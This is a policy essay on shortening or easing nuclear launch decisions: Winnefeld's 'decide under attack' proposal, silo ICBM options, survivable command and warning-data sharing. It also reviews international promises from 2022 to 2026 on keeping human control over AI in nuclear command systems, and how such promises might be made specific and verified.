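Winnefeld, the former NORAD commander, would leave the missiles on alert and let the president issue a new kind of order, which Winnefeld calls "decide under attack". A president who was unsure about a warning could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off at once and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

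This does not shorten any task in the time budget. The president still has to give the order within minutes, in case the attack cuts communications, but no longer has to be right about the warning. The drawback is that most of the silo missiles might stay in the ground during a real attack, though a president who was certain could still launch them immediately.

Some critics say bombers already provide this option, because their crews can turn back. Winnefeld replies that bombers carry only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and may not survive or stay in contact. He also wants the United States to tell its adversaries about the plan, so they do not expect to escape retaliation by confusing or killing the president.

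Winnefeld concedes that the plan could fail if a false warning led to an order and nobody was then able to cancel it. If a false warning produced such an order once in 200 years, and cancelling it failed one time in 1,000, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 200,000 years. But the two failures might have the same cause. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that an attacker could forge convincing signals in several warning systems and then disrupt communications. If such an attack were behind only one in 100 of these orders, and always prevented cancellation, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 18,000 years. Falcone and colleagues respond that staff would have hours to find another way of reaching the forces, and that no explosions would have damaged the network.

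A response that goes ahead unless someone cancels it resembles the "ordering unless vetoed" step on the scale of automation. An important difference is that the president would have to start it, which is why Winnefeld insists that it would not be automatic. But a president might give the order more readily on weak evidence if a later message could cancel it, so every crew would need to be sure of receiving that message.

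Falcone and colleagues go further than Winnefeld and would replace launch under attack altogether. They argue that a president will feel pressure to use the option as long as it exists, and that the warnings it relies on are becoming harder to trust. Hackers could insert false missiles into the data or hide real ones. Software trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles could misjudge a new North Korean one.

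They also argue that the losses from waiting would be smaller than planners once feared, citing simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Russia aimed two warheads at each silo, 200 of 400 missiles would survive only if each warhead had no more than about a 29 per cent chance of destroying its target. The result would also be plausible if Russia had too few suitable warheads to aim two at every silo.

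### Retiring or moving the silo missiles

If the United States had no silo missiles, the deadline at minute 17 of Blair's timeline would disappear. The president would have to worry only about an attack on the leadership and its communications.

Defenders of the silos say that keeping them makes a first strike much harder. Chambers and colleagues write that an attacker now has to hit hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles, and that without the silos an enemy could destroy all American strategic forces by attacking a small set of targets. But that would require finding the submarines at sea, and they saw no credible threat to the submarines in the same study.

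Winnefeld argues more convincingly that the silo missiles should be kept as insurance against a technical failure in the other missiles and warheads. A design fault in the submarine missile, for instance, could affect every submarine at once. But silo missiles could provide this insurance without being ready to launch in minutes.

Another option is a mobile ICBM, which Chambers and colleagues call the most straightforward way to make the force significantly more survivable. But it would be expensive, could disrupt the programme to replace Minuteman and would meet political resistance, so they advised only that the new missile's design should allow for a mobile version later.

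The United States has already made its silos less attractive targets by putting one warhead on each missile instead of several. No treaty now requires such restraint. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If either country adds warheads to its missiles, its silos become more valuable targets and its missiles a greater threat to the other's silos.

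### Leaders and communications that can survive

A president who is confident that someone can order retaliation after the first explosions has less reason to order it before them. Better protection for leaders and communications would allow more time to decide during a submarine attack on Washington, which sets the earliest deadline. It would also make it safer to ignore a warning that might be false.

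Ford builds on this by proposing that the United States keep its missiles ready to launch but make its command network more resilient and improve its missile defences. He thinks these changes could give presidents a credible option to ride out an attack, "arguably for the first time in decades". That would reduce the temptation to launch on warning without starting a race to put missiles back on alert.

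Ford expected little loss of deterrence in return. That expectation is reasonable for command posts and radio links, but less so for missile defences. According to Zhang, fear of American defences is one of the main reasons for China's nuclear expansion. A larger Chinese force could put more pressure on American leaders, the opposite of what Ford intended.

A more durable network would also be expensive. Chambers and colleagues want one that still works after a long conventional war, with enemy attacks on satellites and computers, followed by a large nuclear strike. It would also have to support limited operations in a regional war, and the budget might not cover both. The president would also need to know what the attack had destroyed and which forces were left, so the study recommends deciding in advance what information staff should collect after an attack, and how quickly.

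As Borning argued in the 1980s, nobody can fully test such a network before a nuclear war. But it can strengthen deterrence without being certain to work, because an enemy planning to kill the leadership needs to be almost sure that no order will get through. Each additional aircraft, bunker or radio link makes the enemy less sure.

### More warning and better preparation

Because detection is already so fast, new sensors would mainly help against cruise missiles and gliders aimed at Washington, where a few extra minutes might allow the president to escape. Apart from that case, Chambers and colleagues think the Pentagon should choose sensors based on the needs of intelligence, conventional operations and missile defence.

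They see more promise in strategic warning. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice departures from it, but this skill has declined. If analysts recognised preparations for an attack a day ahead, advisers could meet to discuss responses before any missile flew.

According to the study, analysts might read too much into a rival's movements, but the harm would probably be limited because the warning would lead only to planning. This seems too optimistic, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm.

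The study recommends better preparation as the step with the most benefit at the lowest cost. Officials would write a "nuclear crisis compendium", a handbook on how each nuclear-armed adversary might use its weapons and what a president would need to know. Senior advisers would take part in exercises every year, with a former politician playing the president if necessary. Secure links would keep them connected wherever they were, and a visual display would help the president follow events, much as forecasters' models help people follow a hurricane.

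At best, these measures would turn some of the six minutes that Blair allows for reaching and briefing the president into time for deliberation. Busy officials may not attend the exercises, and someone who has been to only one may rely too much on it. The display also needs care, because a screen that summarises the attack for the president is an obvious place for software to add a recommendation. The air force was already developing such a display in 2019.

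Chambers and colleagues also suggest having more non-nuclear weapons that can strike quickly, so that a president in a regional war could destroy some urgent targets without using nuclear weapons. These weapons would not help with a mass attack on the silos, and a rival might respond to them by building more nuclear missiles.

### Sharing warning data

A false alarm in Moscow endangers Americans as much as one in Colorado. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would compare launch reports. The two countries had already tried something similar over the New Year of 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused false warnings. But the Moscow centre never opened.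 Negotiators disagreed about taxes and legal liability, and relations later worsened.

The centre would have given officers better evidence at the assessment step, and perhaps a faster answer. It could have helped in January 1995, when Norway's notice of its research rocket failed to reach the Russian radar crews. It would have cost very little to run compared with nuclear forces, but each side would have had to reveal something about what its sensors could detect.

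If Russian officers suspected an American attack, a denial from their American colleagues would give them no reason to think it less likely, because the Americans would deny an attack whether or not it was happening. The centre would therefore have been most useful for test flights, research rockets and launches by other countries.

Chambers and colleagues mention a long-standing proposal for the United States to help Russia improve its own warning system. This would partly avoid this problem, because Russian officers would have more reason to trust sensors under their own control. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this during the war in Ukraine.

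### What governments have promised about human control

None of these measures would forbid a government to let a machine order a launch. For that, governments have relied mainly on promises.

| Date | Who | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Statement of national policy |
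| 16 November 2024 | United States and China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law, with no penalty |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | Not binding |
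| 19 November 2026 | United States and China | Humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, by the American account | Leaders' understanding, as officials described it |

The three Western powers made their promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review that October also promised to keep a human "in the loop". A later government can change such policies without legislative approval. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the joint wording as British and French policy but does not mention the United States in that passage.

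Presidents Biden and Xi issued their statement after a meeting in Lima. It is narrower than the Western promise because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it.

Congress included its statement in the annual defence act for 2025. A stricter bill, which was introduced in 2023 but did not pass, would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control.

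#### The UN vote and the treaty review

The 2025 resolution is more detailed than the other promises. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. All the nuclear-weapon states voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia were among the opponents when it passed in committee on 6 November.

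A government can vote against the resolution without intending to automate its launch decisions. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", and may have had similar worries about the nuclear one. In October 2026 India told the assembly's disarmament committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

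Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the next NPT review ended in May 2026 without consensus. The review therefore produced no agreed commitment on human control.

#### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made more progress, though little of it concerned nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

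The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both governments' accounts. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency reported that Xi had spoken of cooperating to keep AI "under human control". Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the promise will work.

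### What the promises allow

Each promise rules out some steps on the scale of automation and leaves others open:

| Promise | Software assesses the attack or recommends a response | Software orders a launch unless vetoed | Software orders a launch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western powers, 2022 | Allowed if people stay involved | Probably ruled out | Ruled out |
| US and China, 2024 | Allowed | Unclear | Ruled out |
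| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed under human oversight | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| US and China, 2026 | Allowed if people stay involved | Unclear | Ruled out |

The second column is unclear for the two US-China promises because a government could argue that a president who can stop a countdown still controls the decision. Even the last column is open to dispute, because a government could accept Lowther and McGiffin's argument that the president decides by choosing the responses in advance, build such a system, and claim to have kept its word.

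A more likely problem is that a person makes the decision but software largely determines it. Suppose a program reports at minute two that an attack is 99 per cent certain, and an officer passes the report on. The president's screen lists one strike option first, and the president approves it at minute six, before any radar data arrive. This would be consistent with all four promises. But the president would have had no independent evidence and, given the effect of automation bias on hurried judgements, might have done little more than confirm the software's choice.

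The 2022 wording comes closest to addressing this, because it covers the actions that inform a decision, but it does not specify what the people involved must be able to do. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant at an American warning base who has less than two minutes to evaluate an alert. He used to check alerts against the raw sensor data, but he can no longer see that data under the new software. He still helps inform the president's decision, but he has almost no basis for disputing an alert.

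### Making the promises specific and checking them

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of Arms Control Today, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A companion feature, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, covers more than the launch decision.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has also started a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. The centre doubts that governments can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era now that there are three major nuclear powers. But it thinks they might agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on most other issues involving AI or nuclear weapons.

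Past false alarms suggest several operational safeguards. Officers could keep direct access to the raw data from at least one type of sensor, as their predecessors had in 1979 and 1980. The system could be set to do nothing if the president did not answer. Software could also withhold any recommendation to launch until radar had confirmed the attack. That last rule would use up much of the available time, since radar confirmation might come only just before the president's deadline.

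Checking whether another country keeps people in control of launch decisions would be much harder than counting its missiles. Satellites can photograph silos, but they cannot show whether a command network needs a person's approval to launch. Even if a state let inspectors read its software, they could not be sure the same version would be running the next day. A physical switch that somebody has to turn would be easier to demonstrate, but it would show only that a person has to act, not whether that person has the time or information to refuse.

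Governments could still learn something about how other countries control launch decisions. If they published the policies that the UN resolution asks for, outsiders could compare those policies with each country's exercises and purchases. Officers could also explain to their foreign counterparts how a warning travels from the sensors to the leadership, without revealing any code. However, a government that had secretly automated its launch decision could lie in both its published policy and its officers' explanations.

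Even without verification, most governments have a strong reason to keep people in control of nuclear launches, since a machine's mistake could destroy their country. A state is most tempted to cheat if it expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. A command system that could survive the attack would reduce that temptation more than another declaration would.
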